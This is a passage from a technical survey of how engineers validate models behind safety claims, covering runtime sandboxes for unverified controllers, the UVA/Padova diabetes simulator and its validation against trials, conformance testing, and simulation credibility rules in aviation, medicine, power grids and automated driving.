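1. It builds a sandbox, a loop around a controller that nobody has verified. The loop reads the sensors, asks the controller for a command, checks the command with a ModelPlex monitor and orders a stop if the check fails. After acting, it checks whether the new readings fit the plant model.
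2. It replaces real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers.
3. It writes the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code does what the program says.

A proof accompanies each step and shows that the sandbox remains safe.

Intervals handle both rounding and overflow. The program stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 cm and the limit is 5.5 cm, the result is unknown, and the robot stops. A sum too large for 32 bits becomes "infinity" instead of wrapping to a negative number. In the car at 46 m/s, the test for acceleration would therefore be false or unknown, and the car would brake.

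The check on the plant must also allow for some error. In the model, a robot at speed v covers exactly vt in time t, but a noisy sensor never measures exactly that distance, so an exact check would raise constant alarms. VeriPhy uses the looser condition from the safety proof, which requires only that the robot have enough room left to continue at its present speed until the next decision.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on a commercial robot built around a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle, with either a correct controller or one with a deliberate fault that made the robot speed up near the obstacle. With the faulty controller, the sandbox took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it. The fallback did not interfere with the correct controller,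 so the sandbox wasn't too cautious to be useful. However, the robot is slow, and the model treats its stops as instantaneous. The distance sensor can be wrong by 3 cm, more than half the 5.5 cm limit, so the team added a separate safety margin.

VeriPhy still depends on several things that it doesn't prove:

- The sensor and motor drivers, which the user writes, must report and act correctly. The proof for the compiled program treats every reading as exact.
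- The unverified controller must not be able to overwrite the sandbox's memory.
- The outside tools that settle the arithmetic in the safety proof must be right.
- The cores of two other theorem provers, about 12,000 lines of code, must be sound, along with some hand translation between them.

If the surroundings don't behave as the plant model assumes, for instance because an obstacle moves faster than the model allows, VeriPhy raises an alarm and can only try to stop. The program may also run out of memory and exit. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work on a new mathematical foundation makes the method more robust and covers more kinds of model.

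The sandbox's guarantee doesn't depend on who or what wrote the controller inside it, provided the controller can't tamper with the sandbox. The controller could be a neural network or code written by a language model. But the guarantee covers only the property that was proved. If a controller repeatedly commanded forbidden speeds, for example, the robot would be safe but would keep stopping unnecessarily.

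### What aviation standards accept

Airliner developers normally follow a standard called DO-178C to show regulators that their software is fit for flight. Its supplement on models, DO-331, lets developers count simulation as evidence that a model meets its requirements, as long as they have written those requirements separately from the model. Otherwise the simulation would only compare the model with itself. The NASA team had to reconstruct such requirements before it could prove anything.

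Another supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Design Verifier's 101 wrong verdicts are failures of soundness. Developers must also justify every assumption and, if they rely on a tool's output without checking it by other means, show that the tool is trustworthy.

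Neither supplement removes the need for tests on the target computer. The VeriPhy robot's control cycle, for example, took between 180 and 220 ms, mostly because of a slow driver for the distance sensor, and the value of ε in the proof had to allow for that.

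## Simulated patients and real patients in insulin control

Tests of the final software and hardware do not check the plant model. One of the best-documented attempts to check a plant model comes from diabetes research, where the plant is a patient's metabolism. A US regulator accepted a metabolic simulator in place of animal experiments, and later trials showed where the simulator was wrong.

### Dosing insulin in a closed loop

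People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so they must take it for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years. Too much causes low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, which can lead to unconsciousness and death. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

An automated insulin delivery system, often called an artificial pancreas, is a closed loop. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every 5 to 10 minutes, a control algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin (Kovatchev, 2012, *Diabetes Technology*). The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which usually lags the blood by 4 to 10 minutes, and the insulin takes time to reach the blood and then to act. The pump also can't take insulin back, so a controller that has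 given too much may be unable to prevent harm, like the car that has accelerated too close to the obstacle.

Small errors matter because insulin is potent. By a common clinical rule, one unit lowers glucose by 1,700 mg/dL divided by the number of units the person uses in a day. For an adult who uses 47 units a day, that is 36 mg/dL per unit. If this person takes one unit for every 10.5 g of carbohydrate and overestimates a meal by 20 g, the extra 1.9 units lower glucose from 120 to about 51 mg/dL.

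### The equations of a simulated patient

The Universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to test control algorithms on a computer before anyone tried them on people. Its central equations, which Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give in full, track glucose in two places. G₁ is the amount in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and G₂ is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle:

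G₁′ = liver output + meal absorption − brain use − urine loss − k₁G₁ + k₂G₂

G₂′ = −muscle use + k₁G₁ − k₂G₂

The terms with k₁ and k₂ are the flows between the two. Insulin acts by reducing the liver's output and increasing use by muscle and fat, which the model computes as

muscle use = (V₀ + V × X) × G₂ / (K + G₂)

The fraction makes glucose use level off when there is a lot of glucose. X is the effect of insulin, which follows the insulin concentration in the blood with a delay, and V is how strongly this patient responds to that effect. Further equations describe how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood and liver, and how food moves through the stomach and gut. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, the simulator has 13 differential equations in total and 36 parameters for each virtual patient.

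It is hard to choose parameters that belong together, because measurements of glucose and insulin in the blood cannot determine them. A patient whose liver releases glucose quickly and whose muscles absorb it quickly can have the same glucose curve as a patient in whom both rates are low. Visentin, in a 2016 doctoral thesis at Padova, explains that the developers worked around this by using a study of 204 people who ate a meal containing a chemically labelled form of glucose while researchers infused two other labelled forms. The labels made it possible to estimate separately how fast glucose entered the blood from the meal and from the liver, and how fast the body used it. The developers calculated the average of each parameter and how the parameters vary together, then drew random sets from that distribution to make 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

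None of the 204 people had diabetes. In the model, the developers replaced the pancreas with an insulin pump, kept the variation between healthy people and shifted some of the averages. For example, they assumed that the liver produces more glucose in type 1 diabetes and that children respond more strongly to insulin than adults do. The variation among the first virtual patients was therefore an informed guess about how people with diabetes differ.

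### Errors in the sensor and the pump

A controller receives the sensor's reading, not the true glucose level, so the simulator also has to reproduce the sensor's errors. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) models three commercial sensors, each with a delay, a calibration error and random noise in which one error influences the next. It compares one of these models with 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 69% of the real errors and 67% of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dL. The comparison covers the size of the errors but not how long they lasted. Duration matters because a controller is more likely to give too much insulin when a reading stays too high for an hour than when it is wrong for five minutes.

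The pump model turns the controller's commands into the stepwise doses that a real pump delivers. Kovatchev and colleagues used it to simulate a failure that nobody could test on a person, in which a pump empties its 300-unit reservoir at its top speed of 150 units an hour. The blood glucose of a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes. By then the pump had delivered 94 units, about two days' supply for the average simulated adult. An alarm set at 70 mg/dL would have come far too late, just as a monitor in the braking car would be too late if it triggered only when the gap reached zero.

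Simulating a day of closed-loop control takes under two seconds per patient, so a one-day run of all 300 virtual patients takes about ten minutes.

### Acceptance in place of animal trials

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing closed-loop insulin control. In April it allowed a trial in people based on simulation alone, and trials began that month in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova, with a controller developed entirely on the computer.

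Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that the FDA had accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments but had not given it an approval label, and that good results on virtual patients do not guarantee good results on real ones. In their view, simulation could rule out bad controllers and test extreme situations, but human trials were still necessary. Later papers often drop the distinction between acceptance and approval. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which tests a controller that combines a neural network with a conventional algorithm, calls the simulator "approved".

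Dalla Man and colleagues note that the FDA's acceptance was also limited to a single meal, for both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor. A user could simulate several meals in a row, but the results would not be realistic, because a virtual patient responded to insulin exactly the same way at breakfast and dinner.

### Low blood sugar in real patients

The developers had checked the 2008 version of the simulator in several ways before the trials. It reproduced how widely patients differ in their response to a unit of insulin, and the glucose curves of adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia. But *The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that patients using closed-loop systems in trials had low blood sugar much more often than the virtual patients did, so the simulator had underestimated how often spontaneous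 episodes occur.

Dalla Man and colleagues describe the revision that followed in 2013. It changed two parts of the physiology, which push in opposite directions:

- When glucose falls below a person's normal level, insulin becomes more effective, so the fall speeds up. The 2008 version left this out. The new one multiplies the effect of insulin by a factor that grows as glucose falls, until it levels off at 60 mg/dL.
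- The body defends itself by releasing glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver put out more glucose. The new version models this release, which weakens the longer a person has had diabetes.

The developers tested the first change on 32 patients whose glucose researchers lowered to 50 mg/dL under controlled conditions. They fitted a simpler model to the data above 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. They expected real glucose to stay higher than predicted because the simpler model had no glucagon, and it did. This supports the idea that the body was resisting the fall. It doesn't confirm the strength of either effect, since a model that overstated the action of insulin would also predict glucose that was too low.

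The revision also lowered the virtual patients' average resting glucose from about 140 to 120 mg/dL, the target in recent trials. From this lower starting point, a smaller error can push a patient's glucose dangerously low. Finally, the developers discarded randomly generated patients with implausible physiology, such as those whose glucose would settle below 300 mg/dL without insulin.

### Testing the revision on 96 meals

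To check the 2013 version, its developers used 24 adults with type 1 diabetes who had each spent two periods of 22 hours in hospital, one with their usual pump settings and one with a closed-loop controller. Each ate a dinner and a breakfast both times, which gave 96 glucose profiles. The researchers gave all 100 virtual adults the same meals and the same insulin as the real patient. For each profile, they picked the virtual adult whose glucose curve came closest and compared the two. Visentin's thesis gives the results for both versions:

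| Measure | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes below 70 mg/dL | 37 | 19 | 32 |

The 2008 version of the simulator matched average blood sugar to within 1 mg/dL but missed about half of the episodes of low blood sugar, so checking only the average would have revealed almost no error.

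The 2013 version matches real patients much more closely on the number of episodes, but its virtual patients spent 50% longer below 70 mg/dL, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In safety testing, overestimating this time is better than underestimating it, because a controller has to be more careful to pass. However, it could lead designers to give too little insulin.

The published paper concludes that the virtual patients are representative of the people in the trial. The test supports a weaker conclusion, for three reasons. First, the researchers chose each virtual patient after seeing the real curve, which shows that one of 100 virtual adults could match the curve for a given meal, not that the simulator would have predicted it. Second, the chosen virtual patients differed from the real ones by 67% on average in the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, partly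 because some real patients were using poor settings. Third, no single virtual adult could match both dinner and breakfast for the same person. Visentin's thesis states that the match does not prove that the model is good or that its parameters vary together in the right way.

The test also left out the controller. Virtual patients received the insulin that the pump had actually delivered, so an error in their simulated glucose could not change the next dose. In a closed loop, the error would change the next dose and could then shrink or grow.

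### Variation over a day

The mismatch between dinner and breakfast pointed to a real change in the body's response to insulin over the day. Visentin fitted the model to data from 47 patients who had each spent 23 hours in hospital three times, eating three meals each time. The model fitted well only when the response to insulin, as well as the absorption of food, could differ between meals. A study of 20 patients at the Mayo Clinic had found that this response tended to be weaker at breakfast than later in the day. A dose that is right for breakfast can therefore be too much for the same meal at dinner, and a simulator would not show this if its patients responded to insulin the same way all day.

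Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, describe a version of the simulator in which each virtual patient's response to insulin varies over the day. It also includes the rise in glucose that many patients have before waking, and new models of sensor error. The developers consider it valid for simulations of one day.

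Simulated patients still leave out much of ordinary life. Visentin had to remove the exercise sessions from the data because the simulator had no model of physical activity, which makes insulin more effective and so raises the risk of low blood sugar. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still lists rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein in meals as weaknesses of the simulator's later version. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated trials in general leave out missed doses, dosing errors and other medicines.

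Researchers also don't always use the best version available. The neural-network controller mentioned above was tested on Simglucose, a free copy of the simulator whose documentation identifies it as the 2008 version, which produced half as many low episodes as real patients had. The test used 20 virtual patients. Even if all 20 had been random draws and none had come to harm, the 3/n rule would only show that fewer than about 15% of such virtual patients would be harmed. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* reports that the commercial edition comes with 30 by default. Using those 30 would lower the limit to 10%, and using all 300 would lower it to 1%.

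### Replaying a clinical trial

Another approach, the replay simulator, starts from a real person's glucose, insulin and meals, recorded over some days. It typically works out what extra input the model needs to reproduce these records. That input stands for everything the model leaves out, such as an unrecorded snack or a bad night's sleep. The researcher then keeps it fixed and reruns the same days with a different insulin treatment.

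Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton, in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024), tested this on a randomised trial in which people used two kinds of automated insulin delivery in turn: a hybrid system, which relies on the user to announce meals, and a fully closed loop, which does not. The researchers built a simulator from each person's data in each mode, giving 64 pairs of subject and mode. They then switched each simulated person to the other mode and compared the outcome with what had happened in the trial. This is a harder test than the one with 96 meals, because the simulator had to predict the results of a treatment that its data did not contain, and the controller reacted to the simulated glucose.

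Villa-Tamayo and colleagues judged the results with equivalence tests, in which a measure passes only if the data rule out any difference large enough to matter clinically. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, can find "no significant difference" just because there is too little data.

Time in range, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, passed the comparison between simulation and trial. In the hybrid mode it was 84.89% in simulation and 84.31% in the trial, and in the fully closed loop it was 76.58% and 77.41%. The confidence intervals allow for a gap of at most about 4 percentage points. Time above range also passed, but time below range, the measure closest to immediate danger, failed.

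This shows only that the data could not exclude a difference that matters, not that the simulated and real values differed. Low glucose values are also hard to get right because they are rare. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026), the 13 adults in the main group spent on average 68% of their time in range and 3.1% below it, or about 45 minutes a day. An error of one percentage point is about a third of the time below range, though it hardly changes the time in range.

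A related measure, the low blood glucose index, did pass. It gives each reading below 112.5 mg/dL a risk score and averages the scores. By Kovatchev's formula, a reading of 100 scores 0.5, a reading of 70 scores 7.8 and a reading of 50 scores 22.5. Because the index also counts readings between 70 and 112.5, it can agree when the time below 70 does not. The replay method therefore seems good enough for comparing treatments by their overall effect on glucose, but the evidence is weaker for using it to decide whether a new controller causes more hypoglycaemia.

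### Neural networks as simulated patients

Researchers increasingly propose replacing the equations with a neural network trained on one patient's records, and they often call the result a digital twin. Balmus and colleagues, however, reserve the full sense of the term for a model that keeps updating with new data and guides the patient's treatment. They know of no simulated trial that has used one.

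A simulated patient must do more than forecast glucose well. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a separate LSTM, a type of recurrent network, for each of 25 patients, 13 from Manchester and 12 from a public American dataset. The plainest version had the smallest error when predicting the next reading, typically 7.0 mg/dL in one group and 5.0 in the other. But over one and two hours, every network did worse than a rule that involves no learning and simply predicts that glucose will stay the same. That rule can't show the effect of insulin, because its forecast is the same whatever the dose.

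A network that only fits patterns in patient records may also wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. People take insulin when their glucose is high or rising, so in the records a dose often comes shortly before high glucose.

To detect this, Ibrahim and colleagues fed each network the same history with larger and smaller insulin doses and checked which way the forecast moved. They also trained a version that received estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate were still active in the body and was penalized whenever more insulin raised its forecast. Among the main versions, this one had the strongest response in the right direction in both groups of patients. Without the penalty, its response went in the wrong direction. The improvement over the plainest network was less clear and depended on the patient group.

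If a simulated patient does not respond to insulin, every controller produces the same glucose curve, including one that empties the pump. Testing a deliberately dangerous controller would expose this fault, as it did in the cruise-control model. If insulin raises the simulated patient's glucose instead of lowering it, a controller that withholds insulin when glucose is high would appear to perform better than one that delivers it.

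The test by Ibrahim and colleagues is a minimum requirement because it checks the direction of the response but not its size or timing. A twin that lowers glucose by half the true amount would pass. They also did not test newer designs that forecast several hours directly. Sun and colleagues see more promise in hybrids, which build physiological equations into a network, but note that the field has no standard benchmark for comparing them. Twins can already help patients in some settings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which twins of people using automated insulin delivery were used to adjust their settings every two weeks, and glucose control improved over six months.

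*Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (Vallée, 2026) argues that a twin used only to forecast needs to be accurate under the treatment patients already receive, while one used to compare treatments also needs evidence about what happens when the treatment changes. Vallée proposes that each twin come with a statement of its target population, time horizon, supported interventions, uncertainty and known failures. For the 2008 simulator, this statement would have had to include its limit to a single meal and, after the first trials, the fact that it produced too few episodes of low blood sugar.

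### Matching the evidence to the risk

The FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator long before it had general guidance on how to judge such models. It published that guidance in November 2023 as *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance builds on a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It covers models based on physical or physiological principles, such as UVA/Padova, but not models that only learn patterns from data, such as purely neural twins.

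Under the guidance, a developer first states the question that the simulation will help answer, then defines the context of use, which is the simulation's exact role in answering it. The developer then rates the model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how badly patients could be hurt if the decision is wrong. A higher risk requires stronger evidence for the simulation.

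The same simulator can therefore need very different amounts of support. The ratings below illustrate how the scheme applies to insulin control and are not the FDA's own.

| Use of the simulator | Influence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two controllers to develop further, with more tests to come | Low | Low |
| Replacing animal trials before a supervised hospital trial | High | Medium |
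| Releasing a controller for home use without a trial in people | High | High |

The 2008 decision resembles the middle row. Simulation was the only evidence, but hospital staff could protect patients from serious harm if the controller made an error. In the trial that supplied the 96 meals, staff drew blood at least every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes when low blood sugar was close. The same error in the simulator would matter much more for a patient asleep at home with nobody watching.

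Evidence for a patient model can come from checks of the code, laboratory measurements, animals or people. As with the simulated drivers, agreement with new data is stronger evidence than agreement with the data used for tuning. Developers can compare a model with individual patients or a virtual population with a real one, and methods exist for measuring the difference in both cases.

The guidance sets no universal threshold for agreement. Developers propose how close it should be and justify their choice, and the FDA reviews their reasoning. The outcome depends heavily on which quantity they compare. The 2008 simulator would easily have met a goal for average glucose but failed one for episodes of low blood sugar.

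## Measuring the gap between model and machine

Engineers can check a model of a car, a robot or a solar plant much as they check the insulin simulator. They give the model and the real system the same starting state and inputs, record what each does, and measure the difference. If they can also put an upper limit on the difference, they can widen the safety margin by that limit so that a claim about the model also covers the real system.

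### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether two systems behave alike when given the same inputs. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines conformance in a way that allows small differences in timing as well as in value. Two recordings are (τ, ε)-close if every value in either one is matched to within ε by a value in the other less than τ seconds earlier or later.

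Suppose the car approaching the obstacle brakes from 20 m/s, and its real brakes act 0.1 s later than the model's. While both cars brake, their speeds differ by 0.6 m/s. A time tolerance slightly above 0.1 s removes this difference, because the real speed curve is the model's curve shifted by 0.1 s. But the real car stops 2.0 m further on, and no time tolerance removes that difference, because both cars are then standing still. An engineer who compared only the speeds with this tolerance would miss the 2.0 m error.

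Abbas and colleagues argue for comparing the real system with its model, rather than testing it directly against the safety property, because engineers often can't see inside bought-in components, many requirements exist only in plain language, and nobody specifies most of what a complex system does. If the real system behaves like the model, it should also share the model's unspecified behaviour.

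To find the worst mismatch, Abbas and colleagues run both systems side by side and use S-TaLiRo, the falsification tool, to search for inputs that drive the outputs apart. They then adjust ε until they find the smallest value for which the search finds no violation. As with any falsification, the search may have missed a larger mismatch.

One of their tests compares two simulations of a car with an automatic transmission. One is a 69-block demonstration model from MathWorks, and the other is a commercial engine simulation with 56 state variables that calculates combustion cylinder by cylinder. Both received the same throttle signal for 104 s. With a time tolerance of 0.0005 s, the smallest workable ε was 4.88, on a measure that combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with vehicle speed in miles per hour. If the whole difference were in vehicle speed, it would be about 2.2 m/s, so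 a car simulated at 20 m/s would really be travelling at 22.2 m/s. It would need 41.0 m to stop instead of 33.3 m, and the extra 7.7 m is almost three times the braking rule's reserve.

The same method can show which details must be implemented accurately. In a standard test problem with 16 modes of motion, Abbas and colleagues made 15 altered versions and required that each one be in a different mode from the original for at most 0.5 s. Moving the vertical boundaries between modes broke this requirement in the first test every time. None of the three versions with altered horizontal boundaries broke it, in 20 searches of 500 tests each. Designers could therefore save effort on the horizontal boundaries. Searches of this length are practical in software, but few teams could do thousands of runs on a real car.

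### When the same input gives different results

Real machines have noisy sensors and varying parts, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore call two systems conformant if their outputs stay within a distance ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the distance is the largest difference at any moment, the definition leads to a useful rule for the braking car:

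P(real run is safe) ≥ P(modelled run is safe by more than ε) − δ

If the real and modelled distances to an obstacle never differ by more than 0.5 m during a run, and the modelled distance always stays above 0.5 m, then the real run is safe. Suppose the two distances stay this close with a probability of 99%, and the modelled distance stays above 0.5 m in 99.9% of runs. Then at least 98.9% of real runs are safe.

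Qin and colleagues estimate ε and δ from paired runs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If 99 paired runs are drawn independently under the same conditions, there is at least a 99% probability that the next pair will differ by no more than the largest difference so far. After a small change to a model, a team can therefore run a few paired simulations instead of repeating a large test campaign. The method is much less suited to rare failures. With a δ of 1%, it can't show that the crash rate is below 1%, and a δ of one in a million would take about a million paired runs, each including a run on the real machine.

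Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead compare how likely each system is to meet a given requirement. They apply this to a full and a simplified model of Toyota's powertrain, and to two lane-keeping controllers, one based on model predictive control and one on a neural network. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can meet a requirement equally often even when their individual runs are very different. This matters little to someone who only wants a failure rate for that requirement, but a great deal to an engineer who finds a crash in simulation and wants to know whether the same situation would cause one on the road.

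### Treating the gap as a disturbance

Designers can make a controller tolerate a gap of known size by treating it as a disturbance. Suppose the car's real acceleration may differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The braking rule must then assume that the car accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and brakes at 5.5 m/s², which raises the distance it requires at 20 m/s from 36.0 m to 39.3 m. If the difference may be 1 m/s², the required distance is 43.2 m. ModelPlex's prediction monitor uses the same idea while the system runs.

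Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the size of the disturbance depend on the state and the command, so that the controller needs a wide margin only where the model is poor. They compare a simple mathematical model f with a detailed simulator f̂ that includes random noise. Both take a state x and a command u and return the state one time step later. For each state variable i, they look for a function γᵢ such that

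|average of f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state and command. They find it as follows:

1. They choose sample states so close together that every possible state lies near one of them.
2. From each sample and for each permitted command, they advance the model by one step. They do the same in the simulator 1,000 times and average the results.
3. An optimisation program finds the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all the differences.
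4. They add one margin for the states between samples and another for the error in the averages.

A design tool then builds a controller that should meet its requirement despite a disturbance of this size. The guarantee is that, with a stated probability, the average run in the simulator meets the requirement, though individual runs can still fail.

The main experiment uses a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from the group's earlier method, which ignores randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which puts its collision rate from that position below 0.3% by the 3/n rule. In a second experiment, the earlier controller let a simulated pendulum leave its permitted range, while the new one kept it inside, judged by the average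 of 1,000 runs. The stated guarantees are 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

The collision counts are better evidence than the guarantees. Putting the paper's printed margins and variance limits for the robot into its formula gives about 57% instead of 95.95%, so at least one of the printed values is probably wrong. The formula also bounds the error for one state and command at a time, whereas the controller relies on the bound holding for all of them at once.

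The bound is also too large. It allows the robot's position to be off by about 0.11 m in each 0.01 s step, but the robot moves at most 0.01 m per step. No controller could steer against a disturbance 11 times the robot's own movement, and the paper does not explain how the design tool dealt with this.

Both sides of the comparison are also software, so the result applies to a real robot only if the simulator closely matches it. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that it does, and they plan to measure the gap against real-world data in later work.

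### From one step to a whole task

A small gap in one step can grow over a long task. If a navigation model underestimates a car's speed by 1% at 20 m/s, its position estimate is off by 2 cm after 0.1 s and by 2 m after 10 s. Errors also build up across subtasks in robots that handle objects. If a learned controller fails 1% of subtasks in simulation and 2% on hardware, a task of 20 subtasks with independent failures will fail 18% of the time in simulation and 33% on hardware.

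Subtask failures in real robots are seldom independent, which makes them harder to predict. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews safety research on robots that carry out long sequences of subtasks. A robot may misunderstand an instruction at the start but do no visible harm until it touches something much later.

Kim and colleagues separate formal guarantees from statistical and experimental evidence, and they warn against treating task success as evidence of safety, because a robot can behave dangerously and still finish its task. Equal success rates in simulation and on hardware would therefore not show that the simulation reproduces the dangerous behaviour. The research priorities they list for the field include evidence that safety carries over from simulation to real robots, and new checks whenever a controller moves to a different robot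 body.

### Solar plants that disconnected

On power grids, engineers can compare models with real equipment on a much larger scale. Solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, software-controlled devices that convert direct current to alternating current. Plant owners submit models of their plants, and planners use them to simulate how the grid would respond to a fault, such as a short circuit on a power line. A plant should stay connected, or "ride through", while the fault briefly disturbs the voltage.

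The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, reports in *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) that major events since 2016 have caused unexpected losses of more than 15,000 MW in total. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own studies afterwards. Solar panels and batteries have both caused problems, and NERC's *2022 CA BESS Disturbance Report* (2023) covers battery plants in California.

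Two of the best-known events happened near Odessa, Texas. *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), a regional body under NERC, reports losses of 1,148 MW in 2021 and 1,711 MW in 2022. Plant owners had made changes after the first event to prevent another.

*Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, from the grid specialists' association ESIG, reports that none of the models for about 1,700 MW of plants in the 2022 event could recreate how their plants had behaved. These included both faster models that simplify the alternating current and detailed ones that follow its waveform. NERC's report on the event is less definite about what the models could do.

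Older power stations are easier to model than inverters because their heavy rotating generators respond according to well-established physics, while an inverter's response depends mostly on its software. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* explains that manufacturers have designed inverters without adequate specifications of what the grid needs from them.

Some models also contain the wrong settings. Texas RE (2025), the regional body for Texas, presented revised definitions that separate this problem from errors in the physics. Model verification confirms that a model's structure and settings match the equipment, and model validation compares the model's results with measurements. To check the settings, NERC (2025) compared the field settings that owners reported for 150 plants with three versions of each plant's model. The table shows how often they matched each version.

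| Setting | Values the owner listed for the model | Owner's model file | Model in grid-wide studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency changes | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response when frequency is high | 44% | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response when frequency is low | 42% | 41% | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before the plant responds | 43% | 42% | 35% |

The strength of response, or droop gain, determines how much a plant changes its output when the grid's frequency drifts from 60 Hz. With a gain of 20, a 100 MW plant changes its output by 3.3 MW for every 0.1 Hz beyond the range it ignores. If the model has a gain of 20 but the real plant has 10, planners counting on 100 such plants would expect 333 MW at 0.1 Hz beyond that range and get 167 MW.

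Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the reported field settings rather than in the models, because many owners had trouble finding basic data and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms. Even then, planners still don't know what the plant will do. In the data, about two-thirds of the inverters' protection settings were also stricter than the equipment needed, so plants could disconnect during faults they were able to ride through.

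In its 2025 alert, NERC urged owners to obtain reports comparing each inverter model with the product's measured behaviour, and to check that the installed plant matches the one the planners studied. It also warned that firmware updates can reset a plant's settings to factory defaults. After such a reset, a previously accurate model no longer matches the plant. Owners had to acknowledge the alert and answer its questions, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

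### Ordinary and extreme conditions

An inverter's protection does nothing while the voltage is normal, so a model that leaves it out would match the plant for years and then mispredict the plant's behaviour in the first serious fault.

The same thing happens with brakes. Suppose the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s² of braking on a particular road, while the model assumes 6. In everyday braking at 2 m/s², the car and the model slow down identically, so the measured gap is zero. In an emergency, a car that accelerated at the limit of the braking rule would hit the obstacle at 8.2 m/s, about 30 km/h. Safety depends on the limits of tyres, motors and sensors, which ordinary use seldom reaches.

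Statistical conformance has this weakness because ε and δ apply only to the mix of inputs in the paired runs. Qin and colleagues therefore give a stricter definition for inputs whose distribution is unknown, such as an attacker's commands. It uses the largest difference any permitted input can produce. That maximum is the right quantity for a safety claim, but a random sample of everyday runs can't estimate it. Simulation-gap functions are similarly limited to the range of states and commands that the researchers sampled.

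Engineers can look for the largest gap deliberately, as Abbas and colleagues do, but driving a real machine to its limits may damage it or hurt someone. Staged tests can also differ from real events. NERC tells owners to use different criteria to judge a plant's frequency response in commissioning tests and during actual disturbances. Records of real disturbances are especially valuable because they contain conditions that nobody would create on purpose. Reproducing such a record is a much harder test for a model than fitting a year of normal operation.

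### Credibility rules for automated driving

Vehicle regulators accept simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, and it bases credibility on five properties:

- what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces measured data
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
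- what training and experience its users need
- whether it suits the purpose and the vehicle's operating conditions

The manufacturer has to document the simulation's versions, data sources, assumptions and known limitations, and the experience of the team behind it. It also has to check the code and the numerical errors, and test how sensitive the results are to the inputs. Riskier uses of the simulation call for closer scrutiny, as in the FDA's scheme for medical models.

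The manufacturer chooses the performance measures, compares the simulation with physical tests, and justifies accepting the remaining difference. It can validate the vehicle, sensor and environment models separately or test all the tools together. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the results so that it can add suitable safety margins. The regulation sets no single tolerance for every simulation, which is reasonable because an error of 0.5 m matters far more when a car passes a cyclist than when it follows a lorry on a motorway.

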